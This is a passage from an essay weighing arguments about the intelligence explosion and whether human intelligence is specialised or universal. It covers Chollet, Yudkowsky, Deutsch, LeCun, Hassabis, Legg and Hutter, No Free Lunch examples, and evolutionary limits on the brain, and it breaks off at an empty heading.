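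Yampolskiy adds examples of software abilities that seem close to magic. Software can estimate what a speaker's face looks like from a voice recording, recover a password from the sound of typing, and tell from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. He suggests testing whether people could learn such a skill by estimating how fast an average person could do the necessary learning and checking whether 120 years would be enough.

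One of his examples comes from LeCun, who imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles its million or so fibres in a random but fixed order. Every image would still reach the brain with all its information. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual part of the brain has mostly local connections and relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. A learning program that made no assumption about which points are neighbours would do equally well with shuffled and original images. Human vision works so well partly because evolution built in such an assumption.

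The same unevenness appears in reasoning. Yampolskiy quotes a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet on a puzzle in which people look for a route through a set of points. People are much worse at finding the longest route than the shortest. On the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar argument from tasks that people find easy. Walking across a crowded room feels simpler to people than playing chess, but chess was far easier to program into computers. This difference makes sense if people are good at the tasks that kept their ancestors alive.

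So the second premise holds up well, and so does the third if it is limited to the claim that some hard problems call for skills people lack. But a machine with human abilities wouldn't necessarily be stuck on those problems. Towell argues in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that people failed to solve protein folding for decades because a protein's shape depends on thousands of parts that all affect one another, while a person can consciously relate only about seven things at a time. Writing down 500 variables doesn't remove this limit, because a person still has to think about them a few at a time. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold succeeded, but people built AlphaFold despite having that limit. A mind that lacks the skills for a problem may still be able to build a machine that has them, and a human-level AI would presumably have that option too.

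Towell finds this alarming because people can build systems whose reasoning they cannot follow and then have to trust the results. Yampolskiy is also alarmed, although he starts from much the same premise as Perez, who reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about risk. Yampolskiy calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Humans do not meet this definition, so human-level AI is not AGI, and any agent that met it would already have every learnable skill. He concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing and that the old dispute about whether the change will be fast or slow "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions".

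But changing the definition of AGI doesn't make progress any faster. If AGI means something that can learn every learnable skill, the long stretch of progress that others place between AGI and superintelligence falls between human-level AI and AGI instead. Yampolskiy more or less accepts this when he writes that the gap between people and AGI is far larger than the gap between AGI and superintelligence. His paper does show that "humans are not general" is not by itself reassuring, because it leaves a great deal of room for AI to surpass them.

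### Intelligence that depends on its situation

Chollet's own best-known argument, a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, goes further than Perez's. He thinks human intelligence fits the human niche so closely that improving the brain alone would achieve little. He writes that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. A newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body on the sea floor might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. On this view, the brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving only the brain is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and changing nothing else.

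Eliezer Yudkowsky went through the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main answer is that being specialised is a matter of degree, and he explains it with coins. Imagine a program that always gives a 73 percent chance of heads. Nothing can beat it on a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time, and it is bad at predicting most others. A second program uses an eighteenth-century rule for coins of unknown bias. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it estimates the chance of heads on the next flip as

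$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

The rule gives 50 percent before the first flip. It gives about 73 percent after 73 heads in 100 flips, and about 8 percent after 7 heads in 100, so within a hundred flips the program nearly matches a specialist on either coin. But if the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles at about one third, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts every flip.

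None of the three can predict every possible sequence, but the rule can predict more kinds than the fixed guess, and the person more than the rule. Yudkowsky ranks an idealised method, Solomonoff induction, above the person, because it would eventually learn any pattern that a short program could produce. No computer can run it, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone could build something more general than a human, but it does show that a mind can be specialised in being human and still be far more general than an octopus. People have walked on the Moon, for example, which was never part of the human niche. The psychologist Gary Lupyan, quoted in Scientific American, gives the example of schoolchildren who pass calculus, which was out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, though he does not think the children are more intelligent than those people were.

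Lupyan explains this by saying that people have accumulated knowledge and changed what they teach, and Chollet would say the same. Chollet is right that minds need a situation to learn from, but his essay is weak where it moves from "some experience is necessary" to "so much is necessary that progress will be slow". Yudkowsky asks why it would matter if an AI needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body. A machine can collect experience very fast in a video game or on a programming problem, but in a drug trial it has to wait to see how the patients respond, however clever it is. The need for experience could therefore slow progress a lot in some fields and hardly at all in others.

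Chollet also argues directly against Good. He says that no individual has ever built a human-level AI or could build one, though civilisation as a whole may manage it with books, computers and the work of countless people. He concludes that a future AI, as one more contributor, could no more build its own superior than "any of us can".

This is a good answer to anyone who imagines a single machine redesigning itself in isolation. It is less effective against a machine that its owners can copy, since 100,000 artificial researchers could use the same books and computers that people do. Yudkowsky also doubts that people combine their intelligence as well as Chollet assumes, citing a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online under the guidance of four strong players. The game is limited evidence about science, because chess favours a single strong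 thinker more than most research does: players can't divide a position among a thousand specialists. But it suggests that matching the work of a thousand people need not take a thousand times one person's brainpower.

In a later post, which Towell quotes, Chollet compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder instead of a tower taller. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into general knowledge, and he thinks this efficiency has an upper bound. Towell takes him to mean that people are already close to it. This is hard to reconcile with the niche argument, since there is little reason to expect a mind that evolution shaped for one way of life to be close to the best possible mind for everything else. Towell therefore objects that the ball is round only in the directions that evolution tested. Chollet himself wrote in his 2019 paper that there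 is no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. The ARC-AGI-3 results from September 2026 are also weak evidence against that bound. GPT-6 Astra solved most of those unfamiliar puzzles in fewer actions than the median human, but it had already undergone an enormous amount of training.

### Whether the same ability builds the next machine

Togelius has a more precise objection to Good's argument. He says an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to be highly fungible, so that the abilities an AI has are the same ones people would need to create or improve it. A plumber can pay a dentist with his wages because money is fungible, but he can't use his plumbing skills to fill a tooth. Togelius suspects that minds are more like skills than money. They may differ in kind, with no one type of intelligence containing all the others.

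Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues that people confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Deep learning had made machines much better at recognising speech, but that skill did not help them improve deep learning. People had to do that, and they found it hard work. He adds that people, too, find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

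This objection is plainly correct for speech recognisers. It is much weaker against human-complete AI, which by definition has the capabilities of a human, including the ability to do AI research. The argument therefore doesn't need to assume that skill at other tasks transfers to AI research.

Whether a human-level machine could design an AI system depends on which human it matches, since an ordinary person cannot design one. A machine that matched people in every occupation, including AI research, could do so, but it would already have a much wider range of abilities than any one person. Defenders of the step sometimes use the lower standard to predict how soon human-level AI will arrive and the higher one to predict what it will do next. If they use the lower standard, they need a further reason to think that a machine that learns like an ordinary person could become a good researcher.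 Training it for longer might be enough, since AI researchers begin as fairly ordinary children, but talent probably matters as well.

Fungibility also matters late in the process of self-improvement. Even if Togelius's doubts about general intelligence are right, machines could still improve themselves at AI research alone, as Chalmers's narrower version of the argument allows. But those doubts make one of Chalmers's correlation obstacles more likely. The hundredth machine might be extremely good at AI research and still be clumsy with people.

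Such a machine might build a separate system for dealing with people, much as biologists and programmers who couldn't predict how proteins fold built AlphaFold, which could. But AlphaFold's builders had a large collection of known protein structures to train it on and a clear way to check its answers. Diplomacy has neither, and a negotiator may not find out for ten years whether a treaty was a good idea. Togelius's point is therefore still a reason to doubt how widely superhuman ability would spread, and the doubt is serious if superintelligence means beating people at nearly everything.

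### Human level as a tipping point

In a separate argument that he calls anthropocentric, Walsh objects that his opponents treat human intelligence as special. He quotes a 2002 article in which Bostrom says that human-level AI leads quickly to AI above human level. Walsh asks whether Bostrom means the level of an average human or of the smartest who ever lived. Human intelligence covers a range within a wider spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people. Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the Earth, and Darwin showed that people are not very different from apes. Walsh expects us to learn from AI that human intelligence is not special either, so he sees no reason why runaway progress should begin at the human level.

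Walsh expects Good's reply, that people can design new intelligence and a machine at their level could too. Walsh says this "supposes its conclusion", because it assumes people are clever enough to build an AI that could set off the process.

That is a fair criticism of anyone who predicts superintelligence outright. It has less force against the claim that human-level AI, if it exists, leads to something greater, because that claim starts from the point where people have already built human-level AI. In 2016 Walsh himself expected AI to pass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and denied only that the growth would be explosive. He also remarked that even a superhuman AI might not be good enough at improving AI to start a runaway process. This could well be true, but the ordinariness of human beings is no evidence for it, because it depends on how hard the next improvement is to find.

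The comparison with Copernicus doesn't help much either. An unremarkable point on a scale can still be a threshold, as 212 degrees Fahrenheit is for boiling water. The threshold in Good's argument is the ability to build better AI, and it probably isn't sharp. If it lies anywhere near the human range, it is more likely to be around the level of a competent research team than that of an average adult. Walsh allows for such a threshold when he says that some level of intelligence may be a tipping point. His argument therefore refutes the claim that there is something magical about matching a human, but Good never made that claim.

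Good and Bostrom also do not put humans at the top of the scale, although the charge of anthropocentrism might suggest that they do. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably the stupidest possible species capable of starting a technological civilisation, and that they filled that niche because they got there first. Goertzel thinks it unlikely that people have reached the maximum of general intelligence even for the environment in which they evolved.

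In *chat with Carlos E Perez about the TAME framework*, a conversation with the biologist Michael Levin, Perez traces the belief that AI threatens human survival to an inability to imagine any intelligence unlike our own. In his view, people know that humans could wipe out every other kind of agent, so they expect the same of a machine. Levin agrees that people are poor at recognising unfamiliar minds. He thinks that if they could sense their own blood chemistry as vividly as they see, they would naturally call the liver and kidneys intelligent, because these organs solve problems all day. But he doesn't conclude that the danger is imaginary, and he thinks that failing to understand very different minds could itself end badly.

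Perez may be right about where the fear comes from, but the fear could still be justified. A villager might distrust the dam above his house because of his grandfather's ghost stories, and the dam might also be cracked. His reliance on the stories is a good reason to ignore his opinion and send an engineer, but it isn't evidence about the dam's condition. Similarly, evidence of anthropocentric bias is a reason to give less weight to a person's hunch that superintelligence is near. It doesn't weaken Good's and Chalmers's arguments, because people can check the premises without sharing the hunch.

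### Understanding people without thinking like them

Perez's argument depends most on his fourth premise, that an AI must share human biases in order to understand humans, but this premise has the least support. A good magician can predict where the audience will look without looking there himself. Psychologists have catalogued dozens of errors that people make when they judge probabilities, and can predict them fairly well without making them on purpose. Goldfeder and colleagues propose designing AI to be strong where people are reliably wrong, as with statistics in many dimensions.

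A weaker version of the premise is more plausible. To follow the hints and grudges in a quarrel as it happens, a system may need something that reacts as people do, because a list of known biases would be too slow and crude. But the system could use a model of a biased person to predict what that person would do, and use better methods to make its own decisions. Novelists do this to some extent when they write convincing foolish characters.

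Without the fourth premise, the conclusion about modules is one possibility among several. A superintelligence might have a separate part for dealing with people, as Perez says. Or the abilities that let it understand people might also be useful to the rest of the system, in which case there would be no clear line between the two. The definition of human-complete AI doesn't settle this, because it requires the capabilities of a human but doesn't rule out others. Goertzel makes this distinction with his term "human-capable AGI", which means a system at least as good as people in every major respect. He expects that by the time such a system exists it will be vastly superhuman in many ways, which would make it an odd choice for a mere interface.

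Goldfeder and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Perez's without relying on shared biases. They argue that a system with limited computing power does better at a task if it uses that power for that task instead of spreading it over many. Evolution and markets favor specialists for similar reasons, and training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for the same capacity. They conclude that different AI systems should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

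They allow that a single system might match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one, as some large language models already do. This exception makes the thesis hard to test, because if a broad system beat every specialist, its success could always be attributed to specialised parts inside it. It also may not matter much for risk whether superhuman ability sits in one network or in a hundred that work together.

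The paper proposes that researchers build "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Its proposed measure is how quickly the system learns new skills. Although the paper is hostile to AGI and rejects the human level as a goal, this target is very ambitious. A system that met the definition could learn to outperform humans at AI research, as well as diplomacy, chip design and anything else they can do. Apart from the time needed to learn, this comes close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The paper predicts that machines will go beyond human ability, and argues that they can do so through practice against themselves or large-scale search, without imitating people first.

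At its most convincing, then, the niche argument bears more on how superintelligence might arrive than on whether it will. It gives good reasons to doubt that engineers must first build something like a person, and to doubt that they would be nearly finished once they had. It gives much weaker reasons to think that machines will stay near human ability. Skipping the human-like stage could even make the transition harder to see coming. A company that planned to become cautious once its AI could recognize unspoken disagreement might wait too long if a research system without that ability had already overtaken its human researchers.

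## The view that human intelligence is already universal

Perez and Togelius think human intelligence suits one species' way of life. The physicist David Deutsch thinks nearly the opposite, that humans crossed a threshold long ago and there is no higher one to cross. In his view, a machine could think faster than people and remember more, but it could never have an idea that people were incapable of having. If he is right, no machine could be as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, which is what Chalmers requires of superintelligence.

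### People as universal explainers

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanations. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that thinkers do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses. For example, someone who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and pack it with dry kindling has to guess what each action is for before they can copy the procedure. Deutsch concludes that every thinker, biological or artificial, creates knowledge in fundamentally the same way, and he calls them all people.

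His argument that no AGI could be qualitatively better at thinking than people has two parts, the first of which concerns hardware. Thinking is a form of computation, and any computer with a universal set of basic operations can perform any computation that any other computer can. Brains have such a set, so they can think anything an AGI can. They are limited only by speed and memory, and technology can supply more of both.

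The other part concerns explanations. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if brains merely lack speed or memory, computers can make up the shortfall, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no amount of computing could make it up, then Rees's claim amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

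Deutsch says human ancestors could already think before modern humans evolved, yet they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. He blames cultures that trained children out of wanting to try anything new. On his account, rapid progress requires a culture that tolerates criticism as well as a universal mind, so thinking machines would not necessarily take off at once. However, AGIs built today could avoid the long delay by learning from such a culture.

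Deutsch also has a demanding idea of AGI. Responding to a test proposed by Sam Altman, he says that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*). A program that did better research than any scientist, but only on problems its owners chose, would presumably not qualify. It could still transform the world, so the absence of AGI in Deutsch's sense would not be very reassuring.

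In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged Deutsch on the differences between people. He pointed out that between 21 and 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked why, if everyone is a universal explainer, not everyone can explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, apart from serious brain defects, people differ in their software, meaning what they have learned and what they want to learn. He gave the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to put in the work.

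Patel then cited identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores he said correlate at 0.8. Deutsch suggested that the adoptive parents might be responding, without realising it, to some trait the twins share. That is possible, but very different families would all have to respond to this unidentified trait in much the same way. Even if Patel is right about the twins, someone who learns slowly may still be able to learn. The
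 evidence mainly shows that universality predicts little about what people will actually come to understand, and is weaker as a refutation of it.

### A person with unlimited paper

A more precise version of the hardware argument uses the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. A person can do this by hand, reading a symbol, looking up the rule, writing the new symbol and moving along the tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine, so a person following its rules with unlimited paper and time could carry out any computation that a digital computer can.

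The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses this fact in his 2008 blog post *The Singularity Is Far*. A Turing machine can check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, which simple machines with a fixed number of internal states can't do. But such jumps in ability end at a threshold beyond which every machine can simulate every other, some more slowly than others. Aaronson therefore doubts that future AIs could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. If an AI thought ten thousand times as fast as a person, people could still follow it in extreme slow motion, taking about 27 years to go through one day of its thoughts.

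Togelius replies that a person with filing cabinets full of symbols is a different system from a person alone. He is right, and Deutsch seems to accept this, since he quotes Einstein's "My pencil and I are more clever than I." But a computer's processor can't do much without its memory chips either, so a fair comparison has to allow external memory to both the person and the processor, or to neither.

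Even a person who is allowed paper could carry out a computation by hand without understanding the result. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and does roughly two arithmetic operations with each of them to produce one word or part of a word. At one operation per second, without sleep, a person would need about 11,000 years to do this. The result might be part of a Mandarin word, but the person would not have learned any Mandarin by producing it. A commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* similarly objects that working out an enormous number by rote doesn't help anyone understand it.

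So the argument shows that a person with paper can produce any output that a computer can, but it doesn't show that the person would understand the output. Deutsch argues for that separately, with his argument about explanations. Aaronson's slow-motion picture needs a similar argument, because a person could watch every step of a process without understanding it.

### General or universal

Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly about this in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

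Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But by "general" he meant that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. LeCun had cited chess as something people are bad at because they lack memory and speed. Hassabis found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747. Elon Musk wrote "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

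LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary. He conceded that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete, meaning able in principle to carry out any computation. But he said such a person would be horribly inefficient at most computations, which matters a great deal when resources are limited, as in a game of chess. By this point neither man denied that people can in principle compute anything but are good at only some computations in practice.

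Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, went further in February 2026, arguing that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are approximately Turing-complete. Even if brains are, they argue, limited memory, time and attention allow people to represent only a minute fraction of all possible functions (rules that assign an output to each input). In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

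The fraction is minute. A function of 100 yes-or-no inputs gives a yes-or-no answer for each of about $10^{30}$ combinations, so there are about $2^{10^{30}}$ such functions. But almost all of them are patternless, and the shortest way to describe one is more or less to list all its answers. No brain could store that list, and neither could any computer that people are ever likely to build. We can therefore infer very little from this count about how far machines could surpass people, because machines would also be unable to compute nearly all the functions that people can't.

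In their *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues avoid the counting. Daily Nous quotes them as calling humans "paradigm examples of general intelligence", which people can recognise without drawing an exact boundary. Goldfeder and colleagues would call this circular. It is circular as a proof that humans are general, but it seems harmless as a way to decide how to use the word "general".

Although LeCun thinks human intelligence is not very general, he says in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that there is "no question in my mind" that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He prefers the term "artificial superintelligence" because it involves no assumption about human intelligence.

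### What No Free Lunch proves

In the same interview, LeCun uses the No Free Lunch theorems, which concern the limits of learning, to argue that nothing could be completely general. Goldfeder and colleagues use them too. One of the theorems states that, on average over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen.

Suppose three fields lie in a row beside a river, and each either floods or stays dry, so there are eight possible outcomes. A farmer knows what happened to the first two fields and has to guess what happened to the third. One method is to guess that the third field matches the second, and the other is to guess the opposite.

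| Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | "Same as field 2" | "Opposite of field 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | dry | dry | right | wrong |
| dry | dry | flooded | wrong | right |
| dry | flooded | dry | wrong | right |
| dry | flooded | flooded | right | wrong |
| flooded | dry | dry | right | wrong |
| flooded | dry | flooded | wrong | right |
| flooded | flooded | dry | wrong | right |
| flooded | flooded | flooded | right | wrong |

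Each method is right four times out of eight. A cleverer method would do no better, because whatever the first two fields did, the third floods in exactly half the remaining cases. With $k$ possible labels instead of two, every method has the same expected error rate on unseen cases:

$$\text{expected error} = \frac{k-1}{k}$$

The proof assumes that all eight outcomes are equally likely. Real floods spread from one field to the next, so suppose the river never produces the two alternating patterns, dry-flooded-dry and flooded-dry-flooded. If the six remaining outcomes are equally likely, the first method is right in four and the second in two, so even this small amount of structure makes the first method better.

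Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, illustrate the same objection with the colour of the sky. If the sky had been blue for a thousand years, someone who thought all sequences of colours equally likely would have to consider green just as probable as blue for tomorrow. They propose giving simpler patterns more weight, and prove that some method then does better than chance. They admit that this proof is extremely weak, and no computer can exactly run the much better method they also describe. So their paper shows that the theorem allows for broad learners, but not that anyone can build a good one.

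Experiments give more support. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that real data are highly compressible, unlike nearly all random data. At most about one random string of bits in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged them as images, and used them to train networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned well, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. They also found that language models tend to generate simple sequences, even before any training. They conclude that one kind of learner can handle a wide range of real problems because those problems share a lot of structure.

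People collected these datasets because they expected to find something in them, so the sample may be biased toward data with learnable patterns. But this is the kind of data that matters for superintelligence, because a machine doesn't have to predict noise to outperform people at science and politics.

The theorem therefore refutes the claim that one system could be good at literally everything, which Hassabis didn't make. It applies equally to brains and machines, so it can't show that either is close to a limit. Shared structure among tasks also weakens Goldfeder and colleagues' argument against spreading limited resources over many tasks, since someone who learns algebra doesn't have to learn it again for physics.

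### Legg and Hutter's measure

If simple worlds deserve more weight, it becomes possible to define intelligence without mentioning humans. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent, $\pi$, is any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

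Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Raising expected reward from 0.5 to 1 in the simpler environment therefore adds as much to an agent's score as raising it from 0 to 1 in 512 of the more complex ones.

Legg and Hutter defend this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated formula with powers up to the fourth also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting also has a technical problem,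 because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Lattimore and Hutter note that this can matter a lot for short descriptions, which carry the most weight in the formula.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure non-anthropocentric but say that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. Togelius guesses that humans would score fairly low on any computable version. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible, since no finite system could do well in so many environments. Their objection is a good reason not to make a perfect score the goal of AI research, but a scale can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

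The measure also reveals a gap in the argument from Turing machines. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. A player who always guesses one head is right half the time, and a player who always guesses none is right a quarter of the time. Both players might have brains that could simulate any computer, and thinking faster wouldn't help because the environment waits for each move. Two systems can therefore be able to compute the same things and still differ in intelligence by this definition, even when neither speed nor memory explains the difference. Deutsch could answer that the worse player can learn the better strategy, and in this game that is easy. In harder games, the worse player might lack the ability to find good strategies.

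### Truths closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn used the term "cognitive closure" for the possibility that a type of mind can't grasp certain truths, and he thought the solution to the problem of consciousness might be one of them. If there are truths that humans can't grasp but some other possible mind could, a machine might discover them, and people would be in the position of Rees's chimpanzee.

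In his answer, Deutsch treats "humans can't explain it" as if it meant "nothing can explain it". But chimpanzees can't explain quantum theory, which isn't supernatural. He therefore needs a reason to think humans are different, and the one he gives is that humans already have the program for creating explanations.

Deutsch concedes to Patel that an ape could probably run a full human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, since its smaller memory would be no great obstacle. If ideas that require such changes count as within a creature's reach, then quantum theory is within reach of apes too, and being able to think something in principle guarantees very little. If they don't count, Deutsch has to show that humans will never need similar changes. He thinks people can always reach a new idea by guessing and criticising. Their record over the last few centuries is impressive,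 but it includes only questions that they have managed to ask and answer.

Nobody can give an example of an idea that no human can have, so there will always be little evidence on this point. A commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* says that people can at most notice their own confusion. Another remembers that in kindergarten they could learn to manipulate symbols as logic requires, but had no idea why anyone would do it. That child could have understood semiconductor physics after about fifteen years of education. But no human alive could learn a theory that took 500 years to learn, even if they could understand each step.

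### Room for superintelligence on either view

Deutsch calls it a fallacy to worry that AGIs could run on ever better hardware, because the same technology will speed up human thought. But a company could move an AGI to faster chips as soon as they arrived, while doctors would need years of trials before connecting such chips to anyone's brain. In the meantime, thousands of fast copies of an AGI could produce scientific ideas far faster than people could study them. Even if a person could understand any one of these ideas, nobody would have time for more than a tiny fraction.

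Deutsch himself says that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and hopes to prevent this by giving them full rights and a place in an open society. That might work, but a dangerous group of that size and speed would be a much bigger problem than a dangerous group of humans. Universality therefore rules out at most what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, not the kinds that come from speed and large numbers.

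If LeCun is right that people are specialists, much better minds than ours are possible, including quality superintelligence. But a single system might not surpass humans in every field. A program that designs proteins, another that proves theorems and a third that negotiates treaties could each outdo the best humans in its own field and be useless in the other two. Together they would meet Bostrom's definition only if something could coordinate them well enough to act as one system, and human specialisation is no evidence of how hard that would be.

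## Where the human level lies

Whether people are specialists or universal explainers, human ability lies somewhere between no ability and the most that physics allows. It might be the upper limit, so that machines could equal people but never surpass them. It might be a local optimum, a design that no small change would improve, although much better designs exist. Or it might be an arbitrary point in that range, which machines would pass without anything special happening there. Biology and the history of programs that have overtaken people offer some evidence about which of these is right.

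### What holds brains back

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and in newborns its share is about 60 percent. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) treat this as a trade-off in *The Wisdom of Nature*. Ancestors whose brains used more energy had to find more food, often when food was scarce. Childbirth also limited brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through a pelvis that must also allow upright walking. Babies could have grown more after birth, but a longer childhood was far more dangerous on the savannah than it is now.

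Neurons fire slowly and also transmit signals slowly. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book on the intelligence explosion, puts the top speed of signals along nerve fibres at 75 metres per second, about four million times slower than signals in a machine. A brain therefore can't quickly do anything that needs more than about a hundred sequential steps, and has to do many things at once instead.

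A machine doesn't have to fit through a birth canal or gather its own food. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 200 megawatts uses as much power as ten million brains, though at many tasks it gets much less done with that power. But a company can build a bigger machine by buying more chips and electricity, while our ancestors had no way to choose bigger brains.

Bigger brains might also have drawbacks unrelated to food or birth. In 2011, the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why people aren't smarter already. If a small chemical change can improve memory, as it does in laboratory mice, natural selection should have produced it long ago unless it had a drawback. Some of the drawbacks they describe arise within a single ability, when people have too much of it. Their main example is attention, which follows the same mathematics as picking berries.

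Suppose that after $t$ minutes at a bush a picker has gathered a share $F(t) = 1 - e^{-0.6t}$ of its berries, and that walking to the next bush takes $T = 5$ minutes. Her average rate is $F(t)/(t+T)$ bushes per minute. It is highest if she leaves at the time $t^*$ for which

$$F'(t^*) = \frac{F(t^*)}{t^* + T}$$

She should leave when the bush starts to yield berries more slowly than her average for the whole trip, including walking. Here that happens after about 2.9 minutes, when she has picked 83 percent of the berries, and she averages 10.4 percent of a bush per minute. She would average 7.5 percent if she always left after one minute and 6.7 percent if she always stayed for ten.

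A drug that made people persist longer would therefore help a picker who gives up too early but harm one who already leaves at the right time. Hills and Hertwig cite drug studies that fit this pattern. In one, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines improved the performance of low scorers on a word-association task and worsened that of high scorers.

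Other improvements weaken a different ability. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii whose memory seemed to have no limits, but who had trouble remembering faces because he noticed every change of expression. Hills and Hertwig think evolutionary theory makes a "supermind", a person enhanced at everything, extremely unlikely.

They were writing about drugs for people, and only some of these drawbacks apply to machines. The picker has one pair of hands, but a company could leave a copy of a program at every bush. It would still have to decide how many copies to pay for, so spending more would ease the trade-off without removing it. Shereshevskii's problem may be more general, because any learner that stores every detail, human or machine, might fail to notice what the details have in common.

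### A test for improving on evolution

Bostrom and Sandberg use the same puzzle to test proposed improvements to human beings. They ask why, if a change would be good for people, it hasn't already evolved. Without a good answer, they argue, we should suspect a hidden drawback. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) divides the good answers into three groups.

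There are three possible reasons why evolution hasn't already made an improvement that people want. The first is that the trade-off has changed. Food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can deliver large-headed babies by caesarean section, so the benefits of a somewhat bigger brain might outweigh the drawbacks today even though they didn't in the past. The second is that evolution couldn't produce the improvement. It had no way to make silicon chips, for example. It can also get stuck at a local optimum, as may have happened with the appendix. A smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may be unable to shrink it away gradually, although a surgeon can remove it all at once. The third is that people want something evolution didn't select for, such as contraception.

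A machine more intelligent than people would pass this test easily, because it is clear why evolution would not have produced one. The machine needs no calories and runs on silicon, and its makers want it to do things like prove theorems, which probably did little to help people leave more descendants.

This is good evidence that human ability is not the highest possible, but much weaker evidence about how hard it is to exceed. Bostrom and Sandberg designed the test for adjustments to an organism that already works. They point out that fitting new wheels to a car is much easier than designing a car, and building AI is like designing the car. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers can't do with the latest technology.

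### Apes and children

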